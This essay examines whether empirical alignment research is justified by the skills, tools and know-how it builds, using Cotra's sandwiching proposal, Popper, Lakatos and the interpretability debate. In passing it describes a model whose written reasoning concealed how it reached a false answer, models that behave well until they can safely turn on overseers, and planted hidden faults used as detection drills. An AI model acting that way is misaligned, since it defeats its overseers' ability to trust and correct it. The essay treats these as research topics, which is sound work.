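# Testing the claim that empirical alignment research pays off in skills and infrastructure

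## What the capacity-building argument says

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems use their abilities as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with these. Depending on the context, the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. Much of the field's concern is about future systems more capable than the people who oversee them, because an overseer who cannot tell good work from bad can do little to correct it.

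Some researchers who run alignment experiments on present-day models defend them both for their findings and for the skills people gain, the software others can use, and the practical knowledge of what tends to go wrong. The capacity-building argument is that these lasting benefits alone make a project worth doing, whatever its technical result.

### Empirical and conceptual research

People usually make this argument about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes this work from conceptual alignment research by how other people can check it. He sees empirical alignment research as much like ordinary science. Researchers run an experiment on a model and propose an explanation, which others can test with further experiments. One of his examples is Burns and colleagues (2023), who tested whether weak supervision can draw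 out a stronger model's abilities. Reviewers can't settle conceptual questions by experiment or formal proof when they have to judge the work, so they rely on thought and argument. His examples of conceptual research include Nick Bostrom's early case, from 2014, for worrying about alignment at all, and several attempts to define "agency" formally.

The line between conceptual and empirical research depends on how the work can be checked, and empirical work may take as much imagination as philosophy. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith would not class it as conceptual research. The line also moves over time. As models improved, researchers could run experiments on ideas about deceptive models that had once been theoretical. The terms vary slightly too. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment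 Research*, adamShimi (2021) called the non-conceptual half "applied".

Two kinds of empirical work come up often in this debate, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and interpretability. RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, people pick the better of two outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Carlsmith cites a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues of a model that worked backward to a false answer while its written reasoning gave a different impression. The researchers traced the internal circuits involved, then intervened on them to test their explanation.

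The general case for learning by building comes from engineering, where much progress consists of making and improving prototypes. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, argues that alignment researchers should likewise practise on the closest available thing to the problem they will eventually face. Working with large models forces them to deal with messy details that a small artificial setting hides. Funders and peers can also tell more easily whether a paper is progress, which helps junior researchers find good mentors. And if serious problems are coming, it is better to meet them while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers have time to study them. These arguments assume that present models resemble future ones in the ways that matter, which critics of the approach dispute.

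### Cotra's 2021 proposal

Cotra's March 2021 post is the fullest early statement of the capacity-building argument for this kind of research, although the argument takes up only one part of the post. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, but wrote in a personal capacity and said that the institution was very uncertain whether to prioritise the work.

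Cotra calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it has the potential to outperform some sizeable group of people at a particular task. The group can be non-experts, such as workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Her example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. Its training text contained a great deal about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when given a health question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to work out how to get the model's best advice, and how people who know less than the model could tell that they had got it.

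She set some limits on what would count. The task should be "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can write down a simple formula or automatic score for success. Go fails this condition because a record of wins and losses is enough to train a program to play very well. Researchers should train an existing large model further without making it bigger, and human judgment should supply at least part of the training signal. The result should also be useful in practice. She reasoned that if nobody would want it, the alignment problem was probably too easy.

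Her most specific suggestion was an experimental design she called "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, expert engineers first train a model to write short computer programs, using their own demonstrations and feedback, and the trained model serves as the benchmark. Then people who cannot code try to train the model to match that benchmark without the experts' help. They may use other models to explain technical terms, split the problem among many people, or have the model justify its choices in simpler language. If they come close, their method has made up for expertise they lack, which is roughly what humans would need when supervising a system that knows more than any of them.

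Cotra knew of no paper that had done all this. The closest was a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, which used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than those the posters had written themselves. Much of what she valued in the study was practical technique. The team worked out quality-control procedures, ways of combining ratings from several people, easier wordings for the questions and better training for the workers. They also learned that pushing the model too hard towards a high score from the reward model produced strange summaries, some repetitive and some offensive, so they penalised outputs that strayed too far from what people had written.

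### Three paths to lower risk

Cotra gave three ways in which such projects might reduce the long-run risk from advanced AI. One she called "practical know-how and infrastructure". She thought any successful approach based on machine learning would probably involve learning from human feedback, and that low-level details would affect how well it worked. Her list of those details is the most concrete account in the post of what there is to learn:

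- which human judges to select;
- how much training and practice to give them;
- what exact questions to put to them;
- how to combine their judgments and check quality;
- which ready-made machine-learning aids can improve human judgment;
- how to build platforms that let researchers gather good feedback easily.

The path she called "better AI situation in the run-up to superintelligence" is that if developers make each generation of models as useful as it can be on fuzzy tasks, people will have better forecasts, policy advice and research help when the most dangerous period arrives. The remaining path is that empirical work might discover or verify a long-term solution. Empirical teams could test conceptual researchers' proposals, or find a method that works given how models actually learn, even if no method would work under the worst assumptions.

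In a footnote, she wrote that some people had told her finding or verifying long-run solutions was nearly all that mattered, because the rest would happen anyway. She roughly estimated that this path accounted for between a third and three quarters of the value, which leaves between a quarter and two thirds for the other two paths together. She did not divide the remainder, so the post contains no estimate for know-how and infrastructure alone. She also conceded that most of the know-how and tools would eventually appear without any special effort. She claimed that early work would bring them sooner and make them better, and she thought this would matter most if advanced AI was coming soon. Testing this claim therefore means asking how much time a project saved.

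### Direct payoff and capacity payoff

The direct payoff of a project is the value of its own findings or methods. The capacity payoff is the value that the people trained, tools built and know-how gained still have after the project ends. Of Cotra's three paths, only the know-how and infrastructure path belongs wholly to the capacity payoff. The other two, a more helpful model and a verified alignment method, are direct results of the work.

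Suppose a team tries the sandwiching experiment with code and the non-coders fall far short of the expert benchmark. The direct payoff may still be considerable, since other researchers can learn from a careful failure which methods not to rely on. The capacity payoff would include things like the platform the team built for collecting judgments, or the engineers who can now run an RLHF project from start to finish. Doubtful cases can be sorted by asking whether the benefit would remain if the project's main finding turned out to be wrong. The platform would still be useful, but the lesson about which methods to avoid would be lost, so that lesson belongs with the direct payoff. Similarly, if the project studies how to select human judges, what it establishes about selecting them is a finding, and a defender who also counts it as know-how has counted it twice.

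The capacity payoff itself has three parts.

Cotra also argued in the post that this work could absorb many more people than the alternatives, though her list of practical details does not mention new researchers. She guessed that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in machine-learning engineering in six to twelve months and begin contributing, and that several such people could work under one lead researcher. She also thought that pioneering the work could advance the careers of people concerned about long-run risk, though she would not support it purely for that reason.

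*Tools*, such as feedback platforms, code libraries and models that assist human judges, exist apart from the people who made them. Other teams can use them, and an outsider can often find out whether any have.

*Know-how* is knowledge of how to do the research well. Some of it gets into papers, where anyone can use it, including companies with no particular interest in safety. The rest stays with the people who did the work and moves when they do, so it is hard to separate from them.

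Lumping these kinds of capacity together makes the argument easier to defend than it should be. A programme may train researchers well but produce no lasting tools. A team may release a widely used code library and then disband, with every member leaving the field. "It built capacity" is true in both cases but doesn't specify which kind, and evidence for one kind does little to establish the others.

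### Two questions for anyone allocating money or time

The same reasoning now supports spending on much more than individual experiments. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the field grew by 3000% over eight years and had more than a thousand people by 2025, and much of that growth came from deliberate efforts to recruit and train people and to create infrastructure. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving reports that its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She also sets out what is often called the multiplier argument, that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact. She notes that this depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and how easily such persuasion succeeds.

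An experiment that trains its staff along the way differs from a programme whose purpose is training, and Cotra wants funders to value the experiment for its results as well. But the case for each relies on a claim about what will remain afterwards. Any such claim raises the questions of whether evidence could count against it and whether it favours one project over another.

Funders need to know what would count as evidence against the argument because they decide whether to renew grants. In principle, an experiment can lose its funding if its results disappoint. But if its backers can always reply that the team learned a great deal, and nobody has said what failing to learn would look like, no result would ever justify stopping. This is somewhat ironic, since the appeal of empirical work was that other people could check it. Cotra's position is open to this problem, because she held that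 the know-how would still matter if the work failed to address the most frightening form of misalignment, in which a model behaves well only until it can safely misbehave.

Funders and researchers always have alternatives, so it matters whether the argument favours one project over another. Nearly any demanding technical project trains the people who do it and leaves some code behind. If the argument rests only on those benefits, it supports a rival proposal equally well, and might even support commercial work that Cotra took care to distinguish from her own. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks many people now joining technical and policy organisations would do more good by starting or joining organisations that build capacity. Someone who takes that advice gives up years of direct work, and needs a reason to think they will build more capacity this way than they would have in the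 research job.

Some capacity-building claims are easy to test but don't set a project apart, while others would set it apart but are hard to test. It is easy to check the claim that a project will teach its staff to train large models, but the same is true of a great many projects. The claim that a project will give its staff a rare feel for how misaligned models behave would, if true, distinguish it from most others, but it is much harder to say what would show the claim to be false.

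## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

Suppose the team from the sandwiching example, whose non-coders fell far short of the expert benchmark, applies for another year of funding. Its members write that, whatever the result, the project built valuable know-how in working with human feedback. The funder has no way to find out whether this is false. The applicants have not named anyone who has the know-how, so nobody can check what that person can do. They have not named a later task the know-how should help with, so any use would count, and if no use has turned up, one still might. They have given no date by which it should prove useful, so it is always too early to judge. They have offered no comparison, so the ordinary learning from a year in any technical job is enough to make the statement true.

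Cotra's own wording sometimes comes close to a claim that no evidence could count against. Replying to a comment under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she described the point of her proposal as "practicing what we eventually want to do, and seeing what comes out of that". This is a fair description of exploratory research, and in 2021 she was trying to interest people in a new area, so nobody should expect an evaluation plan. But any outcome would satisfy the aim of seeing what comes out.

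She replied that know-how would still matter if the work did nothing about treachery, where a model turns on its overseers once it can safely do so. This reply has the same weakness. Its logic is sound, since a project can lose one benefit and keep others that don't depend on it. She also argued that a significant share of the risk comes from more mundane failures, which empirical work is better placed to address. But she did not say who would use the know-how on those failures, when they would use it, or what would show that it had not helped.

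### Falsifiability, and rescues after the event

Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1962), on what separates science from pseudo-science, describes his unease in 1919 with the psychology of Freud and Adler, whose theories seemed to explain everything. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could attribute the murder to repression and the rescue to sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If they had found the effect definitely absent, the theory would have been wrong.

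Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would conflict with it. He also thought confirming evidence should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. Investigators have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory, because otherwise they will interpret whatever they see as fitting it. The loose capacity-building claim does badly by these standards, because a successful experiment is taken to show the team's skill and a failed one is taken to have taught the team a valuable lesson.

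The claim may still be true, and the projects may still be good. Popper said that an untestable idea may be important, and that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths that people later learned to test. But someone who holds an untestable idea cannot count favourable cases as evidence for it.

It would also be too strict to demand that people drop a claim the first time it fails. Imre Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, objected that scientists do not abandon a theory merely because facts contradict it. He described a research programme as a "hard core" of central claims inside a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, further assumptions that its supporters can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Newton's laws, which predict nothing about the night sky without assumptions about where the planets are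 and how heavy they are. When a prediction fails, astronomers can therefore choose whether to blame the laws or one of these assumptions.

Some of these rescues are respectable. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newtonian mechanics seemed to require. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted this move because the new assumption led to a new prediction about where the planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Lakatos contrasted such cases with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, they explained each failure, but the explanations were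 "cooked up after the event" and led to no successful new predictions.

In the capacity-building argument, the hard core would be something like "hands-on alignment work pays off", and the belt would be statements about how it does. Suppose the sandwiching team promised that other groups would use its feedback platform, and none did. If the team now says that building the platform taught its engineers a lot, it has only patched the claim. But it might instead say that outsiders could not install the software, and that once there is a packaged version, three other groups will run studies on it within a year. That reply is like the Neptune rescue because it makes a new prediction, which could prove right or wrong.

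Lakatos also asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may take decades to start making progress. He thought a researcher could honestly stay with a failing programme as long as its record was kept public. Capacity-builders can fairly ask for some of this patience, but probably less than a physicist could. Someone who values early know-how because advanced AI may be close, as Cotra did, cannot also ask for decades of patience.

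### Some capacity, more capacity, or capacity sooner

People who say that a project "built capacity" may mean any of these:

- The project built some capacity.
- The project built more capacity than the same money and people would have built elsewhere.
- The project built capacity sooner than it would otherwise have appeared.

The claim that a project built some capacity is nearly always true, and an hour with the staff would confirm it, so it is of little help to a funder. The comparative claim is that the project built more capacity than a specific alternative would have, which may well be false even of a good project. The speed-up claim is that the project produced the capacity sooner by a stated length of time, which can be true even if the capacity would have appeared anyway.

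Cotra's claim is mainly about speed, since she expected most of the tools and know-how to "eventually be developed anyway". In a footnote to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she said much the same of all three of her paths, adding that there was room to speed up or improve each of them. Paul Christiano led the Stiennon summarisation study out of concern about long-run risk, and Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without him there would have been no human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality "for another year or so". Evidence could count against this guess, because the head start was shorter than a year if an unconnected group already had a similar study well under way in 2020. The guess is about a paper, so it belongs with the direct payoff, but a capacity claim could take the same form.

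An improvement in quality, such as better tools, is just another head start if everyone else eventually catches up. But Cotra also hoped that people concerned about long-run risk could set the standards for a field that was just forming, and standards can last. A defender who means this is making a comparative claim with no time limit, and should say so.

The result of checking a speed-up claim depends on when someone checks it. Suppose that forty researchers outside the large companies would be able to run a human-feedback study by the end of 2030 without a certain project, and that the project brings this forward by a year. An evaluator who counts them at the end of 2029 finds a difference. One who counts in 2031 finds none, and may wrongly conclude that the project achieved nothing. One who counts on the day the project ends finds that its staff have the skill and most other people do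 not, which is true of almost any project. The head start is also useful only if people need the skill during that year. If advanced AI is thirty years away, the forty researchers will have the skill in plenty of time without the project.

The test also depends on whose progress is measured. Cotra valued this experience more for people worried about long-run risk than for an engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed, partly because the engineer is much less likely to keep working on questions that matter in the long run. Her claim is therefore about a particular, though broad, group, and a company already having the know-how would not refute it. But anyone who defends the claim this way should expect to show that the people trained on the project kept working on those questions.

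### Writing the claim down

Lakatos noticed something useful about Popper's test, which is that it applies to the holder of a theory more than to the theory. The same statement can be a dogma or genuine knowledge, depending on whether its holder is prepared to say what would refute it. He recommended asking Marxists what conceivable event would make them give up Marxism, and then added that some Newtonians would have been just as lost for an answer. Applicants for grants may be lost for one too, without being in any way dishonest. It helps to take the question in pieces and to do it before the project starts:

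1. Name the people who will gain something, or the tool that other people will use.
2. Say what they will be able to do that they cannot do now.
3. Name a later task that the skill or tool is for, and make it one that the project itself does not include.
4. Give a date by which someone will have done that task.
5. Say who or what the comparison is, and how far they would have got by the same date.
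6. Write down the result that would make the holder give up the claim, and what giving it up would mean in practice.

The sandwiching team's loose claim was that, whatever the result, it would gain valuable know-how in working with human feedback. A testable version might read as follows. The project will employ four software engineers for a year, none of whom has trained a model on human feedback. Within twelve months of the project's end, at least three of them will have designed and run a human-feedback study on some task other than coding, without help from the project's lead. The team expects that about two in five engineers with similar backgrounds who took ordinary machine-learning jobs instead will have done the same by then. If fewer than three of the project's four engineers do, the team will stop citing know-how as a reason to fund its work.

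The date is important because most capable engineers could learn to run such a study eventually, so nearly everyone would pass if the limit were ten years. The test uses a task other than coding so that the team can't count the project as evidence for itself. It includes the condition about the lead because a good lead can complete a study with people who have learned very little. The weakest part is the figure of two in five, which is a guess. The team could improve it by keeping in touch with the candidates it shortlisted but did not hire.

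The same steps apply to a claim about a tool. The team might predict that, within two years of the project's end, at least three groups with no members from the original team will have published studies using its feedback platform. The prediction would include that these groups would otherwise have had to build their own.

Excuses can protect even a claim as specific as this one from contrary evidence. An engineer might fall seriously ill, or the computing budget might disappear halfway through the year. The team should list such excuses in advance and say how it will treat them, for instance by leaving the sick engineer out of the count. An excuse that nobody listed may still be a good one, but readers are entitled to be suspicious of it. Writing all this down takes little effort, but none of the 17 training programmes in a 2026 audit had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began.

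### How far a result should move belief

Whether anyone should be impressed by a passed test depends on how likely the result was anyway. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

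Suppose the claim is that a programme caused people to enter AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, and the evidence is the common observation that its alumni found jobs in the field. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing alumni in safety jobs is perhaps 90%. If it is false, the chance might still be 80%, because people who win places on a competitive programme were often looking for such jobs already. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 1.125 to 1, or about 53%.

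If a test has a 60% chance of being passed when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the ratio is 3, and a pass moves the same person from 50% to 75%. A failure has a probability of 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, and moves them down to 33%. The rewritten claim about the four engineers is roughly a test of this kind. If a year on the project gives each engineer a two-in-three chance of running their own study in time, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the four succeed is 59%. If the project makes no difference and each has the comparison group's two-in-five chance, the probability is 18%.

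| Observation | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not | Overall chance of its happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni found safety jobs | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% | 85% |
| The stricter test | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% | 40% |

These percentages are only illustrations. If alumni had *not* found safety jobs, belief in the claim should have fallen to 33%, the same as after a failure on the stricter test. The alumni figure can therefore count against the claim, but it would do so only about 15% of the time. In the other 85%, the programme would report a success that is hardly any evidence for the claim. On the stricter test, a person who starts at 50% should expect failure more often than success.

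Repeating a weak observation adds less evidence than it seems to. It would take ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 to match one with a ratio of 3. In practice they would not be independent, because if one programme's alumni were heading for safety jobs anyway, the next programme's probably were too. If the ratio is exactly 1, repetition adds no evidence at all. Popper once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted his earlier cases in the same way and counted each one as further confirmation.

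Popper would not have approved of the arithmetic, since he denied that evidence can ever make a theory probable. But a funder choosing between two uncertain claims needs degrees of belief, and Popper's idea of a risky prediction can be expressed fairly well in those terms, as a prediction that has a low probability if the claim is false.

The claim fails the stricter test 40% of the time even when it is true, and a belief of 33% does not refute it. Step 6 is therefore to state what giving up the claim would mean in practice. For a team of four, it might mean no longer listing know-how as a benefit in the next grant application. A funder with ten similar grants can combine the results and draw a firmer conclusion.

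It also helps if the defender and a critic write down their own percentages before the results come in. They may agree that a true claim would pass 60% of the time but disagree about how often a false one would, with the defender saying 20% and the critic 55%. Their dispute is then about what comparable engineers would have done without the project, which they can find out.

### When nobody can observe the real payoff

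The rewritten claim is about engineers and studies, but this work is funded to lower existential risk, the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, made this objection in a 2026 debate about how training programmes assess themselves. He argued that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that near-term proxies for it might be highly misleading. He added that the outputs he cares about most, such as new research organisations and field-defining work, typically take six to eighteen months to appear after a fellowship. He said he would still like to see an independent evaluator with real expertise in AI safety.

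Kidd is right that a funder cannot learn how much the risk fell by counting engineers. But for a project to lower the risk by building skills, people have to gain those skills sooner than they otherwise would have, do better safety work as a result, and thereby make a catastrophe less likely. Kidd's objection is strongest against the last step. Anyone can observe the earlier steps, and the payoff depends on all of them. If engineers who spent a year on the project are no quicker than engineers who did not, the project did not speed them up and cannot have lowered the risk that way.

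Evidence about skills can therefore defeat the case but cannot prove it, and partial evidence against a skills gain weakens the case in proportion. Suppose a funder puts the chance that a project sped up its engineers' skills at 50%, and the chance that such a speed-up noticeably lowers the risk at 10%. The chance of a payoff by this route is then 5%. It falls to about 3.3% if the engineers fail the stricter test and rises to 7.5% if they pass. Either result should affect the funder's decision, even though the 10% remains as uncertain as before.

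Scientists have often been in a similar position. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers had no telescopes good enough to detect the shift until 1838. They had settled the question in his favour long before then.

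Measures that can rise without the thing they stand for are a harder problem. The number of people in safety jobs can rise because a programme moved its alumni into posts that equally good people would have filled. It can also rise while the work does harm, and researchers still disagree about whether RLHF, on balance, made things safer. Evidence that a project taught a skill quickly cannot settle whether the skill is harmful, so a defender of the claim has to argue separately that it is worth having.

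Still, some intermediate predictions are much better than others. A good one is about something that must happen for the project to lower the risk, and that probably would not have happened by the stated date without the project. Predictions about job titles often fail the second test, as the 80% in the example was meant to show. Predictions about publications can fail both, because a paper may have nothing to do with the skill in question. The best predictions are that people will do a new and relevant task by a certain date, or that outsiders will rely on a tool when they have other options. Kidd's six to eighteen months is a real drawback, but a speed-up claim can hardly avoid it. If the project is supposed to give people a year's head start, and advanced AI is supposed to be close, the benefit has to appear fairly soon or it will come too late to help.

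A defender might reply that some skills, like those of a fire brigade, will only show their worth in an emergency. Even so, a drill could test them beforehand. Cotra guessed that milder forms of treachery would appear in models before the full-blown kind, and that researchers with experience of empirical work would be able to seek them out and study them. Someone could deliberately plant a hidden fault in a model, give the model to several teams, and see whether teams with that experience find the fault faster than equally able teams without it. The test would be limited because a planted fault is one that somebody has already thought of, and the treachery that worries people most may not resemble it. But a defender who expects the experience to help could still say beforehand how much faster the experienced teams should be.

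## Checking whether the argument would justify any project

If, in the drill, teams with experience of empirical work find the planted fault faster than equally able teams without that experience, a funder would have good reason to think the experience is useful. But the funder would still not know which project to pay for, because several quite different projects might have given people the same experience.

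### The argument in steps

The capacity-building argument, in its usual loose form, has two premises:

1. The project will leave behind trained people, tools or know-how.
2. Trained people, tools and know-how will help someone make advanced AI safer later on.

The conclusion is that the project is worth doing, whatever its technical result. The substitution test replaces the original project with a different one and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. If the premises are still true, the argument supports the new project too, and the defender has to decide whether to accept that.

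One test case is commercial product tuning, in which a company might pay people to rate a customer-service chatbot's answers and train the chatbot on the ratings. Its engineers would learn which raters to choose, how to word the questions and how to combine conflicting judgments, and they would probably build a platform for collecting ratings. That covers most of Cotra's list of practical details, so the premises hold about as well as they do for her own proposal. A defender might agree that the chatbot project does some good, but would not agree that a safety funder should pay for it.

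The argument from skills and infrastructure would also justify training a larger model. The staff learn to run very large training jobs, and other researchers can then study the model. Cotra granted in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that new large models can create openings for empirical alignment research. But she excluded training them from her proposal, giving GPT-4, then still in the future, as an example. She thought the question of whether scaling models up is good or bad on balance was complicated.

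Work on raw capabilities, such as developing a more efficient training method, produces some of the most skilled people in machine learning, and a few of them may later move into safety. The argument would therefore justify this work too. Many defenders would reject that conclusion outright because the work could bring dangerous systems closer, but the argument has no premise about harm on which they could base the rejection.

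The argument also applies to conceptual alignment research, in a slightly different form. Someone who spends two years failing to define agency formally may leave no tools behind, but may have learned which definitions are hopeless and taught a student or two. Defenders of the argument can accept this result, and Cotra said she broadly supported conceptual research. But anyone who prefers hands-on work then needs a further reason. Cotra's was that conceptual research was often too foggy for people to make progress without a particular kind of inspiration or taste, so fewer people could contribute to it.

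The last substitute is a machine learning doctorate on an unrelated subject, such as forecasting crop yields. The student spends several years learning to design experiments, handle data and write papers. A defender would probably agree that this is decent preparation for alignment research, but not that an alignment budget should fund it.

A defender can accept that most of these projects are worth doing, and perhaps all of them except the work on raw capabilities, if "worth doing" means better than doing nothing. But if it means a better use of the money than the alternatives, the premises don't support the conclusion for any project, including the original one, because none of them is about an alternative.

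### When "proves too much" is a refutation

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish conclusions that its defenders reject. For example, the argument that a herbal remedy must be safe because it is natural would also show that hemlock is safe. Hemlock is natural but poisonous, so the argument fails. This doesn't show that the remedy is dangerous, and there may be good trials showing that it is safe.

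The objection refutes an argument only if the argument claims that its premises settle the matter, the premises are as true of the substitute as of the original, and the defender really rejects the conclusion about the substitute. A defender can answer the objection by accepting that conclusion, as Cotra could with conceptual research, or by adding a premise that is false of the substitute. Adding a premise is legitimate, but the argument then depends mostly on that premise, which needs evidence of its own.

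Many arguments claim less than this. A funder may say only that a project's training value counts in its favour. The substitution test can't refute that, because training value can count in favour of many projects at once, but it can show that the consideration is weak. If 95% of good projects train people, and so do 90% of poor ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so learning that a project will train people should hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

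So the objection refutes the claim that the skills and tools a project produces are enough on their own to justify funding it, but only weakens the claim that they are one of several reasons to do so.

### Electricity, astronomy and interpretability

This objection was central to a 2023 dispute about interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected nearly all of the 20 ways in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had suggested the work might reduce risk. In one item on his list, Nanda doubted whether interpretability needed such a justification, since it was hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems would not help. Segerie replied that people and money are limited, so the work has an opportunity cost even if it helps.

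Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs make things possible that nobody could have imagined earlier. He asked readers to imagine someone describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Interpretability, he wrote, was "our clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of deep learning, and he considered this enough to recommend it. Segerie replied, "This proves too much," and argued that the only way to tell whether a research direction is promising is to examine it in detail and list its main difficulties.

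Ngo was defending the prospect of discoveries, so his argument is more about the direct benefits of interpretability than the skills it builds. But it has the same structure as the loose capacity-building argument, because both rest on benefits that nobody can specify yet.

Segerie's objection works well against the analogies. Nobody can describe the uses of a breakthrough before it happens, but the same is true in a field that will never have one. Electricity and astronomy come to mind because they succeeded. Alchemists also studied striking phenomena for centuries but never made gold. If unforeseeable benefits are enough to recommend interpretability, they are enough to recommend almost any basic research, so they don't help a funder decide which project should get a grant.

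Ngo had a good reply, though. He said that people seeking fundamental breakthroughs should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where feedback from reality is rapid, and that a standard excluding such reasoning would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past. Many projects don't meet his criteria, and an outsider can at least partly check whether one does. The substitution test is also hard to apply to the claim that an approach is "our clear best bet", since only one approach can be the best.

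Another commenter, interstice, challenged that comparative claim. Interstice argued that if the aim is a principled theory of deep learning, it would be better to work on one directly, for instance by developing the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of how very wide networks learn. Interpretability would then be most useful for finding where such theories fail. Ngo answered that a theory of deep learning has to connect neural networks to the real world, and he doubted that this kind of mathematics would help much with that. He later pointed Segerie to this exchange as a more productive kind of argument.

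Ngo and Segerie were closer on this point than they sounded, since both ended up wanting reasons specific to interpretability. Ngo also agreed that, on Segerie's figures, too many junior researchers were probably choosing it, and Segerie did not want interpretability research to stop. They still disagreed about harm. Research on raw capabilities also offers fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback, so by Ngo's criteria it would be worth doing unless something else counts against it. Segerie thought interpretability might itself speed up capabilities and wanted to weigh that. Ngo distrusted arguments against doing useful work because it might encourage other people to do bad things.

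### What drops out of a comparison

The reason the loose argument fails to choose between projects can be written as a short piece of algebra. Let D be a project's direct payoff, after subtracting any harm it does, and let C be its capacity payoff. If projects A and B cost the same and their payoffs simply add up, A is better when

D(A) + C(A) > D(B) + C(B)

which is the same as

C(A) − C(B) > D(B) − D(A)

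If A has a smaller direct payoff than B, it beats B only if its lead in capacity payoff exceeds its shortfall in direct payoff.

Each capacity payoff has a general part, which any hands-on project of that size would produce, and a part specific to the project. The general part shouldn't affect a choice between projects of similar size. For example, if a funder is choosing between the sandwiching team and an interpretability team, both will teach engineers to run experiments on large models, find bugs and write up results. The capacity payoffs left to compare are the sandwiching team's feedback platform and experience of managing human judges, and the interpretability team's tools for tracing a model's internal workings. If the funder expects the interpretability team's findings to be more valuable, the platform and experience must be worth more than the tracing tools by at least that difference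 to justify choosing the sandwiching team.

It is hard to argue that a project is worth doing whatever its technical result, because the less it is likely to find out, the more its contribution to skills and infrastructure must exceed that of the alternatives. If a project is expected to find nothing, its extra contribution must be worth at least as much as the findings the alternatives would produce.

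General training value counts when the alternative would not produce it. A funder comparing a hands-on project with conceptual research, or with keeping the money for next year, should count the engineering skills. It also counts when the costs differ. If project A costs twice as much as project B, A should be compared with two projects like B. Together they will train about as many people as A, or more if B is cheaper because it needs less computing power. General training value can therefore favour several cheap projects over one expensive one.

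Adding the payoffs is a simplification, because a platform may be worth more if the team's main method also works. Estimating the terms plausibly is a separate and harder task.

### What can set a project apart

A defender who wants the argument to favour one project has to add a premise specific to that project. Four properties seem to help most.

Only closeness to the later task excludes the crop-forecasting doctorate. Cotra relied on it when she preferred large models to small artificial settings, and again when she compared her proposal with mainstream work on robustness and interpretability. People doing that work use fairly large models, but she thought they paid little special attention to models that know more than their overseers. Closeness is a matter of degree, and much of the work of making a model useful for one job may be specific to that job, so the defender should be able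 to name the part that will carry over.

Requiring that commercial actors neglect the work rules out most product tuning, because the company's engineers will gain their skills without a grant. In 2021 Cotra guessed that spending on human demonstrations and feedback was within about a factor of ten of spending on other alignment research, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year at the high end against tens of millions. She expected little of the spending on demonstrations and feedback to go into helping people supervise models more capable than they are. But she argued that for most people the value of joining an area first rises and then falls as it fills up, because an empty area has no mentors, no one to hire and no audience.

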